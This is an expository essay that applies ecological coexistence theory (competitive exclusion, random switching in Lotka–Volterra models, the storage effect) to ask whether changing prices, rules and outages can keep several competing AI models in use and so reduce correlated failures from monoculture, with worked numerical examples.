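# Can fluctuating deployment conditions keep a variety of AI models in use?

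## The question and the ideas it rests on

People and organisations choose among competing AI models, and the reasons to prefer one over another keep changing. Suppose two models, A and B, can both draft a company's contracts. A is cheaper in March. In April its developer raises the price, in June a regulator restricts it in one country, and in July it goes down for a day while B keeps running. By autumn the company mostly needs code, which A writes better. Ecologists have proved that changes of this kind can sometimes let two competing species survive where constant conditions would leave only one. Could changing conditions of use also keep competing AI models in use, and would that make everyone's AI less likely to fail at the same time?

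The second half of that question comes from a worry about *monoculture*, in which many users or institutions depend on the same model, or on models that behave nearly alike. For example, a city would have a monoculture if every large employer screened job applications with the same model. *Correlated failure* means that several systems fail on the same case, or at the same time, more often than independent systems would. In that city, an applicant whose CV the model wrongly rejected would be turned down by every large employer, whereas with a mixture of screening systems, at least one would probably have accepted the CV. An outage at the model's provider would also be a correlated failure, since it would stop every employer's screening at the same time.

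Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan put the worry into mathematical form in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best option to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would, because everyone who uses the shared rule makes the same mistakes. The structure of the AI industry gives the worry some force. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build their products. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against settling the matter by the common, quick analogy with farming, where one blight can destroy a crop of a single variety, and the arguments over harm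 need weighing on their own.

### Why one competitor should win

Ecology's starting point is *competitive exclusion*, the result that, under constant conditions, the better of two competitors for one resource eliminates the other, even if its advantage is tiny.

A made-up example shows why. Two species live on one resource, and R is the amount left uneaten. Each species' growth rate per head is R minus the fixed level it needs to break even, which is 2.0 for species A and 2.1 for species B. A's growth rate is 0.1 higher than B's whatever R is, so the ratio of A to B rises by about 10 per cent per unit of time. If they start with equal numbers, A outnumbers B by a thousand to one after about 69 units. Meanwhile, A eats the resource down towards 2.0, below the level B needs to break even.

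*The Competitive Exclusion Principle in Stochastic Environments* (Hening and Nguyen, 2018) sets out the general version, which covers any number of species and resources, before extending it. If there are more species than resources, growth depends linearly on the resources, and growing populations use the resources up, then at least one species goes extinct. This result also assumes that the species affect each other only through the resources, individuals within a species are interchangeable, space is uniform, and nothing changes over time. If one of these assumptions doesn't hold, the conclusion can fail. For example, two predators can share one prey species if one eats the larvae and the other eats the adults.

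That list matters for AI because the theorem assumes identical users with identical needs in unchanging conditions, and no actual market for AI models is like that. Several models could therefore survive for reasons unrelated to fluctuation. They might serve different users, as the two predators eat different stages of their prey.

### The plankton puzzle

The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson described the best-known case in which exclusion seems to fail. Phytoplankton are microscopic, mostly plant-like organisms that drift in the upper waters of lakes and seas, and nearly all of them need light, carbon dioxide and the same few minerals. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked how so many species could live together in well-mixed water that offers hardly any separate places to specialise in. Natural waters run short of nutrients, at least in summer, so competition should be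 severe. By the exclusion principle, one species should have outcompeted the rest.

Hutchinson's main suggestion, which dates back to a 1941 paper, was that competition between species never finishes. The season changes, a different species gains the advantage, and the earlier leader declines before it has eliminated any of the others. Whether this works depends on how long one species needs to replace another compared with how long the environment takes to change significantly.

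When one competitor can replace another much faster than conditions change, it wins before they shift. Hutchinson placed laboratory animals in this category, and possibly fast-breeding bacteria. When replacement is much slower than change, as for birds and mammals that live several years, each competitor has to cope with the whole range of conditions, and one still excludes the others. Only when the two times are similar does the contest stay unsettled. Hutchinson expected this for organisms with generations of days or weeks, including plankton.

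The same comparison applies to AI models, but it is not obvious where they fall. A programmer who uses models through a common interface can switch between them in an afternoon, while a hospital that has tested and certified a system may take years to replace it. Every's *Why winners sometimes take all, and sometimes don’t*, a business commentary, applies Hutchinson's argument to companies, including the question of why Lyft survives beside Uber, but does not cover AI models.

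Hutchinson saw a "great difficulty" with the suggestion. If a variable environment controls the competition, chance should sometimes wipe out a species. Yet the remains of certain diatoms (algae with glassy shells) in the mud of Linsley Pond in Connecticut showed that the same species had lived together for very long periods. Hutchinson doubted that they kept dying out and returning from elsewhere. Large numbers protect plankton from one kind of chance extinction, the kind caused by random births and deaths. Hutchinson considered a species so rare that an ordinary survey would hardly detect it, with one individual per litre in the top metre of a one-square-kilometre lake. He estimated that it would still have a billion members and would need over a million years to reach even a one per cent chance of random extinction. An AI model has no such protection, because one developer can withdraw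 it in a single day.

Fluctuation is only one proposed explanation for species coexistence. Hutchinson also considered predators and mutual help between species, and ecologists continue to propose others. In *Interspecific information use facilitates species coexistence in ecosystems*, Tao, Kang and colleagues (2025) find that coexistence can result when predators use information from other species. In *Moving beyond the “Diversity Paradox”*, Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022) question how much competition-based frameworks can explain about species diversity.

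### Delay is not coexistence

From here on, *coexistence* means that all competitors survive in the long run and each tends to recover when it becomes rare. This recovery distinguishes coexistence from a contest that one side is losing slowly.

Ecologists test for coexistence with the *invasion rate*, the long-run average growth rate of a competitor while it is rare and its rival is established. A rare competitor tends to recover if this rate is positive and to decline further if it is negative. Hening and Nguyen state that two species that can each survive alone will coexist if both invasion rates are positive. The equivalent test for AI models would be whether a model with one per cent of users, facing a rival with nearly all the rest, gains users on average over many changes in price, rules and tasks.

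The two made-up species show how fluctuation can fail this test. The weather could swap their break-even levels, so that A needs 2.0 and B needs 2.1 in some seasons and the reverse in others. If a season lasts ten units of time, the ratio of their populations changes by a factor of about 2.7 before it reverses, which leaves neither species close to extinction. This looks like the unsettled contest Hutchinson described.

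An established species neither grows forever nor dies out, so its average growth is zero and the leftover resource must average out at that species' average break-even level. If the good and bad seasons balance exactly, that level is 2.05 for both species, so the rare one has an invasion rate of zero and no tendency to recover. When seasons vary randomly in length, gains and losses accumulate like the results of coin tosses, and a long unlucky run can make either species arbitrarily rare. If A needs slightly less than B on average, A's invasion rate is positive and B's is negative by the same amount. The two rates in this example always add up to zero, so they can never both be positive, however much the weather varies.

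So competitors need more than alternating periods of advantage to coexist. Something else must give each an advantage when it is rare. One such feature is what ecologists call the storage effect, and theorems on environments that jump at random between fixed states show other ways for competitors to coexist. Hening and Nguyen give an example in which two species coexist even though both environments favour the same one, which Hutchinson's explanation would not predict.

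### From species to models

Applying any of these ideas to AI requires deciding what each part corresponds to. The *deployment environment* in the last row is the conditions, such as tasks, prices, rules and availability, that determine which model people choose at a given time.

| Ecology | AI models | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Model | Doubtful: developers revise and copy models |
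| Abundance | Share of use | Mostly, though use can grow while share falls |
| Birth | Adoption | Mostly, though one firm may choose for many users |
| Death | Abandonment | Doubtful: a developer can withdraw a popular model, or bring an old one back |
| Limited resource | Users' demand | Doubtful while the market is growing |
| Weather | Deployment environment | Doubtful: some changes never reverse, and competitors cause others |

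The top row is the weakest because a species that is losing cannot decide to become more like the winner. In Lo and Zhao's model (*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, 2026), a population that adapts only by natural selection can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour starts out rare. A population whose members learn and pass on what they have learned does not have to wait for the rare type to spread. AI development is closer to the second case. Lo and Zhao also analyse a single lineage in an environment that flips at random between two states, each of which rewards a different action. The lineage that grows fastest splits its members between the two actions in proportion to how often each one succeeds. By the same logic, a changeable market might end up with only one model, a generalist that copes with every condition.

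The resource row is doubtful for a different reason. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* examines worldwide app-store data for seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that the leading assistants took users from one another. Exclusion is unlikely while there are new users for every assistant. According to the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), an announcement of the same research, this coexistence may fade as growth slows. I think the data are therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about how assistants compete when demand is fixed.

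Winter returns every year, but a general fall in prices, which the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports for language models, may never reverse, and a steady trend can favour one competitor permanently. Prices also respond to buyers in a way that weather does not respond to plankton. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), prices, capacities and ratings shifted with the AI agents' choices. The agents reached an extreme consensus on the first day, and whether it lasted depended on the market's institutions.

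### What researchers have already tried

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a coexistence model with a fluctuating environment to competing AI models, or to have estimated an invasion rate for any of them. Many papers borrow from ecology, but for other purposes. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three risk indicators from ecological models. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model the growth of one population of cooperating agents, with no rival population. *Model Medicine* (2026) proposes a field of "Model Ecology" that would study niches and competition among models, which is the relevant subject, but the field is still mainly a proposal. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) covers coexistence between people and machines, not among AI models.

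Two studies examine competition between models more directly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who pick a model for their AI assistant and tend to copy peers who are doing better, a process much like selection acting on models. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) compares language models in pairs. A player with no competitors would clearly prefer Llama 3.1 to Phi 3.5, but once enough players compete, both models keep some of the market. The same held for every pair in the sample. Neither result relies on changing conditions, and the second means that finding several models in use does not prove that fluctuation kept them there.

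### Two claims that can come apart

The hope behind the comparison is that fluctuation keeps several models in use, and that having several models in use means fewer joint failures. Either claim could be true while the other is false, and testing them requires different evidence.

Usage figures bear on the first claim. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many different models, to calculate the effective number of models in use. This measure gives little weight to models with tiny shares. Two models with equal traffic count as 2, while a split of 90 to 10 counts as about 1.2. The effective number rose by a factor of 2.4 between January 2025 and August 2026. Variety therefore increased, at least among OpenRouter's customers, but the leading models also became closer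 in measured performance, which could spread usage even without fluctuating conditions.

The same figures have almost no bearing on the second claim. For example, two models might each serve half of all users and each get 10 per cent of cases wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both fail on 1 per cent of cases. If they make the same mistakes, both fail on 10 per cent, and the second model gives no protection against error, although it would still help during an outage of the first. The usage records would be identical in both situations, so someone has to give both models the same cases and compare their wrong answers to tell the situations apart.

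## Mathematical results on random switching

The two made-up species in alternating seasons had invasion rates that always added up to zero, so the weather could never help both. In some other models, both rates can be positive. The clearest results concern *random switching*, in which conditions jump at random times between a few fixed environments, each with its own rules of competition. An outage at a model's provider or a regulation that takes effect overnight is such a jump, unlike a slow, steady fall in prices.

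### Two species and two environments

Benaïm and Lobry (2016), in *Lotka Volterra with randomly fluctuating environments*, analysed the standard equations for two competitors, which ecologists name after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Let x and y be the abundances of species X and species Y. Within a single environment:

growth of X per head = α(1 − ax − by)

growth of Y per head = β(1 − cx − dy)

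All six coefficients are positive. α and β are the growth rates without crowding, and the other four measure the effects of crowding by X on itself (a), Y on X (b), X on Y (c) and Y on itself (d). An environment favours X if a is less than c and b is less than d, which means that crowding by either species holds Y back more than X. If such an environment lasted forever, Y would die out through competitive exclusion and X would settle at an abundance of 1/a.

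Suppose there are two environments, each with its own six coefficients. Environment one switches to environment two at rate λ₁, so it lasts 1/λ₁ units of time on average, and environment two switches back at rate λ₂. The chance of a switch in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the current environment has lasted. In the long run, environment one is present for a share λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) of the time.

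That last assumption suits outages better than it suits contracts, which tend to change on their renewal dates. The method does not require it, though. *Ergodicity and regularity properties of ODEs with semi-Markov switching* (2025) includes a proof that the same two-species model still has a well-defined invasion rate when the waiting times follow other distributions.

To find Y's invasion rate, imagine that Y is so rare that it has no effect on X. X then heads for 1/a₁ whenever environment one prevails and for 1/a₂ whenever environment two does, and it keeps chasing whichever target currently applies. Over a long time, X spends a definite share of its time at each abundance in each environment. Call this long-run distribution μ. Y's invasion rate is Y's growth rate averaged over μ:

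Λ_Y = ∫ β₁(1 − c₁x) μ(dx, 1) + ∫ β₂(1 − c₂x) μ(dx, 2)

Here μ(dx, 1) is the share of time spent in environment one with X's abundance near x. The first integral adds up Y's gains and losses in environment one, and the second does the same for environment two. X's invasion rate, Λ_X, comes from the same calculation with X and Y swapped.

In most models such averages are hard to calculate. Benaïm and Lobry derived μ exactly for this one, so both invasion rates follow from the twelve coefficients and the two switching rates.

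### Four outcomes

The signs of the two invasion rates settle what happens in the long run, with probability one:

| | Y's invasion rate is positive | Y's invasion rate is negative |
|---|---|---|
| **X's invasion rate is positive** | Both species survive | Y dies out |
| **X's invasion rate is negative** | X dies out | One species dies out, and chance can decide which |

When both rates are positive, the populations keep fluctuating, but their long-run distribution doesn't depend on the starting numbers. When both are negative, neither species can recover once it is rare, so whichever first goes through a long stretch of unfavorable conditions is likely to die out. An AI market of that kind could look varied for a while and still end with one model, and nobody could predict which one.

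A market with dozens of models requires a version for many species, which Hening and Sabharwal (2025) provide in *Population Dynamics Under Random Switching*. They show that all the species persist if some missing species has a positive invasion rate in every long-run state where at least one species is missing, and in every mixture of such states. Their theorem also lets the switching rates depend on the species' abundances, which matters for AI because competitors cause some of the changes in their own environment.

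### How the favoured species can lose

All four outcomes remain possible when both environments favour X. Benaïm and Lobry proved that switching between two such environments can let Y survive alongside X, or even drive X to extinction. This is possible because an environment "favours" X only in the sense that X eventually wins there, and Y can be ahead for a while before that.

One of their simulations illustrates this. Let N be the combined abundance of X and Y. In a roomy environment, X's growth per head is 1 − N and Y's is 5(1 − 2N). In a crowded environment, X's is 5(1 − 3N) and Y's is 1 − 4N. X grows until N reaches 1.0 in the roomy environment, while Y stops at 0.5. In the crowded environment, X stops at 0.33 and Y at 0.25. X tolerates more crowding in both environments, so it would outcompete Y in either one if that environment lasted long enough.

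Fast switching doesn't give it that time. Suppose the environment flips so quickly, with equal time in each state, that N stays near 0.4. Putting 0.4 into the four formulas gives these growth rates per head:

| | Roomy environment | Crowded environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species X | +0.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Species Y | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

At this level of crowding, Y grows faster than X in the roomy environment and shrinks more slowly in the crowded one. X would have an advantage only if N rose well above 0.4 in the roomy environment or fell well below it in the crowded one, but the environment switches too soon for either to happen, so X dies out.

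In another set of simulations, Benaïm and Lobry made Y limit its own growth slightly more in the crowded environment and kept everything else the same. Both species survived at one switching speed, but X died out when switching was ten times faster. If switching were very slow, Y would die out, because X would have time to outcompete it in each environment. So the same two environments, in the same proportions, can produce three different outcomes depending only on how often they alternate.

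Very fast switching is equivalent to a constant environment in which each species' growth is the average of its growth in the two original environments, weighted by the proportion of time spent in each. If every such average also favours X, Y dies out at any switching speed. If some averages let a rare Y grow, then for each of those proportions there is exactly one critical switching speed above which Y's invasion rate is positive. Benaïm and Lobry had left this as an open question, and Malrieu and Zitt (2016) answered it in *On the persistence regime for Lotka-Volterra in randomly fluctuating environments*.

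An AI model in Y's position would gain users quickly in a boom and lose them slowly in a slump, even though a rival would beat it if either the boom or the slump lasted. A model with free sign-up and expensive cancellation might behave this way. But switching can also eliminate one of two species that would coexist in either environment alone. Malrieu and Tran (2016), in *Lotka-Volterra with randomly fluctuating environments*, considered every pairing of four kinds of environment: those that favour X, those that favour Y, those in which both would survive, and those in which the starting numbers decide. For each pairing, they found an example that yields all four outcomes as the switching rates vary.

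Larger communities behave similarly. In *Random Switching in an Ecosystem with Two Prey and One Predator*, Hening, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that switching can allow all three species to survive when neither environment alone would, and can also eliminate species that survive together in each environment alone.

### When random change cannot help

Random change can also take the form of *white noise*, which consists of small, independent shocks at every moment rather than jumps between distinct states. Hening and Nguyen proved that the simplest kind, in which the shocks to per-capita growth do not depend on abundance, does not prevent competitive exclusion. At least one species still dies out if there are more species than resources and growth depends linearly on the resources.

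The reason is easy to see with two species and one resource. Let R be the amount of resource left over, bᵢ the efficiency with which species i turns it into growth, and αᵢ that species' death rate. Before adding noise, the growth rates per head are:

species 1: b₁R − α₁

species 2: b₂R − α₂

Subtracting b₂ times the first from b₁ times the second cancels the two terms containing R and leaves b₁α₂ − b₂α₁. This constant doesn't depend on how crowded the environment is or how rare either species has become, so the competition moves in one direction at a steady rate. Since neither species can grow forever, the loser shrinks towards zero.

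White noise changes the speed of that drift and sometimes its direction. Volatility reduces long-run growth. For example, a population that grows by 50 per cent and then shrinks by 50 per cent ends up at 75 per cent of its original size. In the equations, noise with variance σ² has the same effect as raising the death rate by σ²/2. Suppose both species have an efficiency of 1 and their death rates are 0.5 and 0.6. Without noise, species 1 wins. If only species 1 is exposed to noise with a variance of 0.4, its effective death rate rises to 0.7 and species 2 becomes the only winner.

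Hening and Nguyen found two ways to avoid this result without switching. Two species can share one resource if the shocks grow with a species' own abundance. In one of their examples, the invasion rates are 1.9 and 2.02. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper also reports a remark by the ecologist Peter Chesson that the finding has no clear biological interpretation. Two species can also coexist if one of them benefits less from extra resource when the resource is already plentiful.

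Random switching can also prevent exclusion, because the multiplier that makes R cancel in one environment may not work in another. If the same multiplier works in every environment, the contest again drifts in one direction and exclusion returns, unless the weighted death rates tie exactly. Hening and Nguyen's Theorem 5.1 calls for this uniformity in a general form. It requires a single set of weights c₁, c₂ and so on, not all zero, for which the weighted efficiencies of the species add up to zero for every resource in every environment. With two species and one resource, that means the ratio b₁/b₂ never changes. The made-up species in alternating seasons satisfied the condition because both always had an efficiency of 1.

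The condition suggests which changes might matter for AI models. R would correspond to users who are available to be won, efficiency to how fast a model gains users when more are available, and the death rate to how fast it loses users regardless of how many are available. Suppose a price rise makes an extra 2 per cent of a model's users leave each month, regardless of market conditions. It changes only the death rate, so alternating price rises of this kind could not, by themselves, keep two models in use. A rule that bars one model from new public contracts would change the ratio, because it would reduce how much that model gains from available demand without changing its rival's response. This mapping is inferred from the equations and assumes the market has a single kind of demand.

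Hening and Nguyen also conjecture that at most m times k species can coexist with m resources and k sufficiently different environments. If this limit carried over to AI models, switching between two conditions could sustain at most two models in a market with one kind of demand.

### An example worked by hand

Hening and Nguyen also prove that two species can coexist on one resource when each of the two environments favours a different species. Their example is simple enough to check by hand.

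The resource starts at 2, and each individual of either species uses up one unit, so the leftover is 2 minus the total abundance. Species 1 has a death rate of 0.66 and an efficiency of 1 in both environments. Species 2 has a death rate of 1. Its efficiency is 1 in environment one and 5 in environment two. A species breaks even when its efficiency times the leftover equals its death rate:

| | Environment one | Environment two |
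|---|---|---|
| Leftover that species 1 needs | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Leftover that species 2 needs | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Winner if the environment lasted forever | Species 1 | Species 2 |
| Rate at which the environment ends | 1 | 5 |
| Share of time | 5/6 | 1/6 |

Start with species 1 established and species 2 rare. Species 1 is indifferent to the environment, so it stays at an abundance of 1.34 and leaves 0.66 of the resource. In environment one, species 2 then grows at 0.66 − 1 = −0.34. In environment two it grows at 5 × 0.66 − 1 = 2.3. Its invasion rate is the average of these, weighted by time:

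(5/6)(−0.34) + (1/6)(2.3) = 0.1

Species 2 can therefore recover from rarity even though it is losing five sixths of the time. It gains a lot in its short good spells because its efficiency is high then. In bad spells, its low efficiency makes it less sensitive to crowding, an effect ecologists call buffering.

It is harder to work out whether species 1 can invade species 2, because species 2 does respond to the environment. When species 2 is established, the leftover falls towards 0.2 in environment two and rises towards 1.0 in environment one. The invasion rate of species 1 is the average leftover minus 0.66, so species 1 can invade if species 2 leaves more than 0.66 on average.

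Hening and Nguyen report an invasion rate of about 0.137 for species 1, but their listed coefficients give about 0.049 in Benaïm and Lobry's formula. Both rates are positive, so the conclusion that each species recovers when rare and the two coexist still holds, although a much smaller error could overturn it if the rate is 0.049.

### The effect of switching speed

Suppose only the switching speed changes, while the environments and their shares of time stay the same. The invasion rate of species 2 is still 0.1, because species 1 leaves 0.66 of the resource at any speed. The invasion rate of species 1 changes with the speed, and its two limits are easy to calculate from the coefficients, although the original paper does not give them.

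If switching is very slow, species 2 has time to settle in each environment. It leaves 1.0 five sixths of the time and 0.2 the other sixth, an average of about 0.87. Species 1 needs 0.66, so its invasion rate is about 0.21.

If switching is very fast, species 2 has no time to respond to either environment, and its abundance stays close to a single value. Its efficiency averages (5/6)(1) + (1/6)(5) = 5/3, so it breaks even when the leftover is 1/(5/3) = 0.6. Species 1 needs more than that, so its invasion rate is negative (−0.06) and it dies out.

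A small piece of bookkeeping connects the two limits. An established species has zero average growth, and for species 2 this means that its average leftover in environment one and its average leftover in environment two must add up to 1.2 at any speed. Species 1 benefits when more of that 1.2 falls in environment one, which prevails five times as often. Slow switching puts 1.0 there, and fast switching only 0.6. The formula for the long-run distribution supplies the cases in between:

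| Switching speed | Leftover in environment one | Leftover in environment two | Average leftover | Invasion rate of species 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very slow | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.87 | +0.21 |
| Rates of 1 and 5 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.71 | +0.05 |
| 2.4 times as fast | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Very fast | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.06 |

Coexistence in this example therefore ends when the environment changes about 2.4 times as often as Hening and Nguyen assumed. That is a narrow margin for applying the result to AI, where nobody has measured the switching rates or how users respond. Applying it also assumes that the two competitors keep their traits and that no developer adds a generalist that does well in both environments.

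Faster switching can help a rare species. In the roomy and crowded environments, species Y could survive only if the environment changed quickly enough. Malrieu and Tran proved that when the two environments favour different species, a species' invasion rate either rises steadily with switching speed, falls steadily or stays the same, depending on the sign of one combination of the coefficients. These theorems therefore don't support a general claim that a more turbulent market protects variety, or that a calmer one does, because the effect depends on how each competitor responds to each environment.

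### Long bad spells

Very slow switching would be a mistake for real populations, even though the invasion rates in the table, 0.21 and 0.1, seem to favor it. A real species cannot recover once its last member dies, but the equations treat abundance as a continuous quantity, so they allow a species to shrink to a trillionth of an individual and grow back when conditions improve.

In environment one, with species 1 established, species 2 shrinks at a rate of 0.34, so a population of a million would take about 41 units of time to fall below one individual. At the original switching rates, environment one lasts one unit on average, and a spell of 41 units is improbable enough to ignore. If switching is ten times slower, the average spell is ten units, and about one in 58 lasts long enough to eliminate species 2. At a hundredth of the original speed, about two in three spells last long enough.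 The invasion rate of species 2 is 0.1 at all three speeds. This is a correct long-run average, but it includes huge gains during good spells, which species 2 can't make once it is extinct.

In this example, an intermediate switching speed is therefore safest for finite populations. Hutchinson also expected coexistence at intermediate speeds, though for a different reason.

The irregularity of random switching adds to the danger. *A loser in both environments can survive by switching between them* (Noronha and Kaneko, 2026) studies a predator that dies out in each of two constant environments. The predator's growth rate per head is the amount of prey minus its death rate. In environment one, the prey settle at 1 and the death rate is 1.1. In environment two, the prey settle at 2 and the death rate is 2.1, so the predator shrinks at a rate of 0.1 in both. But just after a switch from environment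 two to environment one, there are still nearly 2 units of prey and the death rate has already dropped to 1.1, so the predator grows at a rate of up to 0.9 until the prey decline. The opposite switch harms the predator only briefly, because the prey recover quickly in environment two.

The predator survives if conditions switch often enough. Spells of equal length must be shorter than about 1.4 units of time. If their lengths vary randomly, they must average less than about 0.65, because some bad spells will be long, and these harm the predator more than long good spells help it. Noronha and Kaneko add that a finite population can die out by chance even when switching is faster than the critical speed. They also know of no explicit experimental evidence for this kind of survival, so support for the most surprising prediction of switching theory still comes from mathematics and simulation.

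Since chance can eventually eliminate one side in any finite contest, some researchers instead study how likely each competitor is to take over completely and how long that takes. *Dynamics of fluctuating populations in multi-state switching environments* (2026) examines both questions for two strains of microbes, one of which grows slightly more slowly than the other. Its environments pass through intermediate states, so resources recover and run down gradually instead of jumping between plenty and scarcity. These may be the more useful questions for AI models, because a market in which one model takes fifty years to displace another is, for practical purposes, varied.

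Models are also likely to disappear well before they lose their last user. If a developer withdraws a model once it has lost 99 per cent of its users, the same rate of decline leads to withdrawal in about 14 units of time instead of 41. When switching is ten times slower than in the original example, about one bad spell in four would last long enough for the model to be withdrawn, compared with one in 58 that would eliminate the population of a million. Under the theorems, such a model survives because its invasion rate is positive, but it could recover only if its developer kept it running through the bad spell.

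## When fluctuation protects the rare competitor

Given the coefficients, the theorems on random switching give the sign of an invasion rate, but they don't explain why both rates are positive for some pairs of competitors and not for others. Starting in the early 1980s, Peter Chesson and others developed a more general account in ecology that splits an invasion rate into parts, each measuring one way that being rare can help a competitor. The best-known part that depends on fluctuation is the *storage effect*, in which competitors favoured at different times coexist because bad conditions and strong competition do not combine to cancel their gains.

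### Taking turns is not enough

Harsh conditions keep populations small, and small populations may compete less, so many ecologists expected harshness to let very similar species live together. Chesson and Huntly (1997) objected in *The roles of harsh and fluctuating conditions in the dynamics of ecological communities* that this reasoning accounts for the benefit of weaker competition but not the harm of slower growth.

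The two made-up species from the start show how the harm and benefit of a harsher climate can cancel out. If the climate raises both species' break-even levels by 1, fewer individuals survive, which leaves more of the resource for each survivor. But A keeps the same advantage over B at every level of the resource, so it eliminates B as quickly as before.

Fluctuation fails in the same way whenever growth takes the form that it had for those two species in alternating seasons:

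growth of species i = Eᵢ − C

Eᵢ measures how good current conditions are for species i, and C is the competition that both species face. Over a long period, C has the same average for both, so the species with the higher average E wins, no matter how often the lead changes.

This is a problem for Hutchinson's explanation of the plankton. The Oikos blog post *Is Hutchinson's zombie idea about coexistence not a zombie after all?!* contrasts his explanation with Chesson and Huntly's analysis of a general class of models.

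### The three ingredients

The storage effect depends on competitors responding differently to conditions, an interaction between conditions and competition, and a covariance between the two, according to *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure* (Johnson, Godoy and Hastings, 2022).

Fluctuation can protect a rare competitor only if the competitors respond differently to changes in conditions. *Response correlation*, written ρ, measures how similarly two competitors respond to the same changes. It is 1 if they always respond alike, 0 if their responses are unrelated and −1 if whatever helps one hurts the other equally.

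With an interaction, the harm done by competition depends on the conditions, so growth is no longer E minus C. The useful kind is *buffering*, in which a species is less sensitive to competition in bad conditions. Buffering helped species 2 in Hening and Nguyen's example, where taking away 0.1 units of the resource lowered its growth rate by 0.5 in its good environment but by only 0.1 in its bad one.

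Covariance means that good conditions and strong competition tend to occur together, as they do for a common species. According to the University of Arizona's *The Storage Effect*, a dominant species demands more resources as its conditions improve, and because it is numerous, it bears most of the extra competition itself. A rare species causes hardly any competition. If it also responds to conditions differently from the dominant species, its good periods come when the dominant species is demanding less, so it can grow with little competition.

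Timing can break this link. Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Towards a heuristic understanding of the storage effect*, point out that a storage effect requires good conditions to last long enough to overlap with the competition they cause. In a standard model of annual plants, if good conditions make more seeds germinate, the plants crowd the ground that same year, and a storage effect can arise. If good conditions instead make each plant produce more seeds, the crowding comes the following year, when the weather has already changed, and the covariance between conditions and competition disappears. Similarly, a price cut for an AI model might draw users away from rivals at once, or it might bring in revenue that pays for a stronger sales team a year later, after rivals have matched the price.

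Chesson and Huntly (1988), in *Community consequences of life-history traits in a variable environment*, argued that when good conditions bring more competition, buffering promotes coexistence, whereas competition that hurts most in bad conditions promotes exclusion. Both conclusions reverse if good conditions bring less competition.

For species that are identical except in how they respond to conditions, Johnson and colleagues derive a short formula:

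storage effect ≈ −ζ(1 − ρ)θσ²

Here σ² is the variance of each species' response to conditions, and θ is how strongly an established species' response affects competition. The interaction, ζ, is how much competition's effect on growth changes as conditions improve. Buffering makes ζ negative, so the expression is positive. The storage effect is the amount that fluctuation adds to a rare species' growth rate in this symmetric case, and it is proportional to 1 − ρ. If all species respond alike, it is zero no matter how large the fluctuations are.

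### Fish on a reef

Chesson and Robert Warner found the effect in 1981 in a model of coral-reef fish. Adult fish hold territories, and space is the only scarce resource. Each season the adults spawn, then some die and leave their territories empty. Larvae returning from the open sea enter a lottery for the empty territories, each with the same chance, and those that win none die. The number of larvae per adult varies from year to year, but the adults' chance of survival does not.

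Johnson and colleagues explain the result with two fish species, a red one that breeds well in hot years and a blue one that breeds well in cold years. Suppose blue fish are rare. In a cold year the numerous red fish produce few larvae, so the blue larvae face little competition for empty territories and do very well. In a hot year red larvae flood the reef and mostly compete with each other, so the red population can barely grow, however favourable the year.

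Because some adults survive the hot years, the blue fish don't lose everything they gained in the cold ones. Warner and Chesson, in *Coexistence mediated by recruitment fluctuations*, describe the gains of good periods as stored in the adult population, hence the name "storage effect". In the original model, the species cannot coexist if no adult lives to a second season.

### The same lottery with users instead of territories

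The model translates easily into a market for AI models. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data. Each user is a territory, and the model that the user currently relies on is the occupant. In each period a fraction d of users choose again, and the rest stay where they are. A model's chance of winning a user who is choosing depends on its current share of users multiplied by its pull, which covers price, quality, legality and everything else that makes it attractive at the time. Its share then changes as follows:

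new share = old share × (1 − d + d × pull ÷ average pull)

Suppose one model is rare and its rival has nearly everyone else. The average pull is then almost exactly the rival's. Let the rare model's pull be four times its rival's in half of the periods and a quarter of its rival's in the other half. Its share is multiplied by 1 − d + 4d in a good period and by 1 − d + d/4 in a bad one, so its long-run growth rate is:

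growth rate when rare = ½ log[(1 − d + 4d)(1 − d + d/4)]

If a tenth of users choose again each period, the rare model's user count is multiplied by 1.3 in a good period and by 0.925 in a bad one. Its growth rate is about 0.092, so its share doubles every seven or eight periods while it remains rare. The situation is symmetric, so the rival would recover at the same rate if it became rare. Both invasion rates are therefore positive, and the two models coexist.

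If all users choose again each period, the multipliers are 4 and ¼. They cancel exactly, and the growth rate is zero.

Rarity helps because a dominant model loses more users in a bad period than it gains in a good one. When d is 0.1, a model with 99 per cent of users gains 0.07 of a percentage point in a good period, because nearly everyone it attracts was already using it, but loses 0.29 of a point in a bad period.

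A rare model can even be worse than its rival on average. Suppose some permanent weakness multiplies its pull by the same number below 1 in every period. This table gives the lowest multiplier that still lets it recover:

| Users who choose again each period | Growth rate when rare, with no handicap | Lowest multiplier that allows recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.092 | 0.49 |
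| 50% | 0.223 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.092 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

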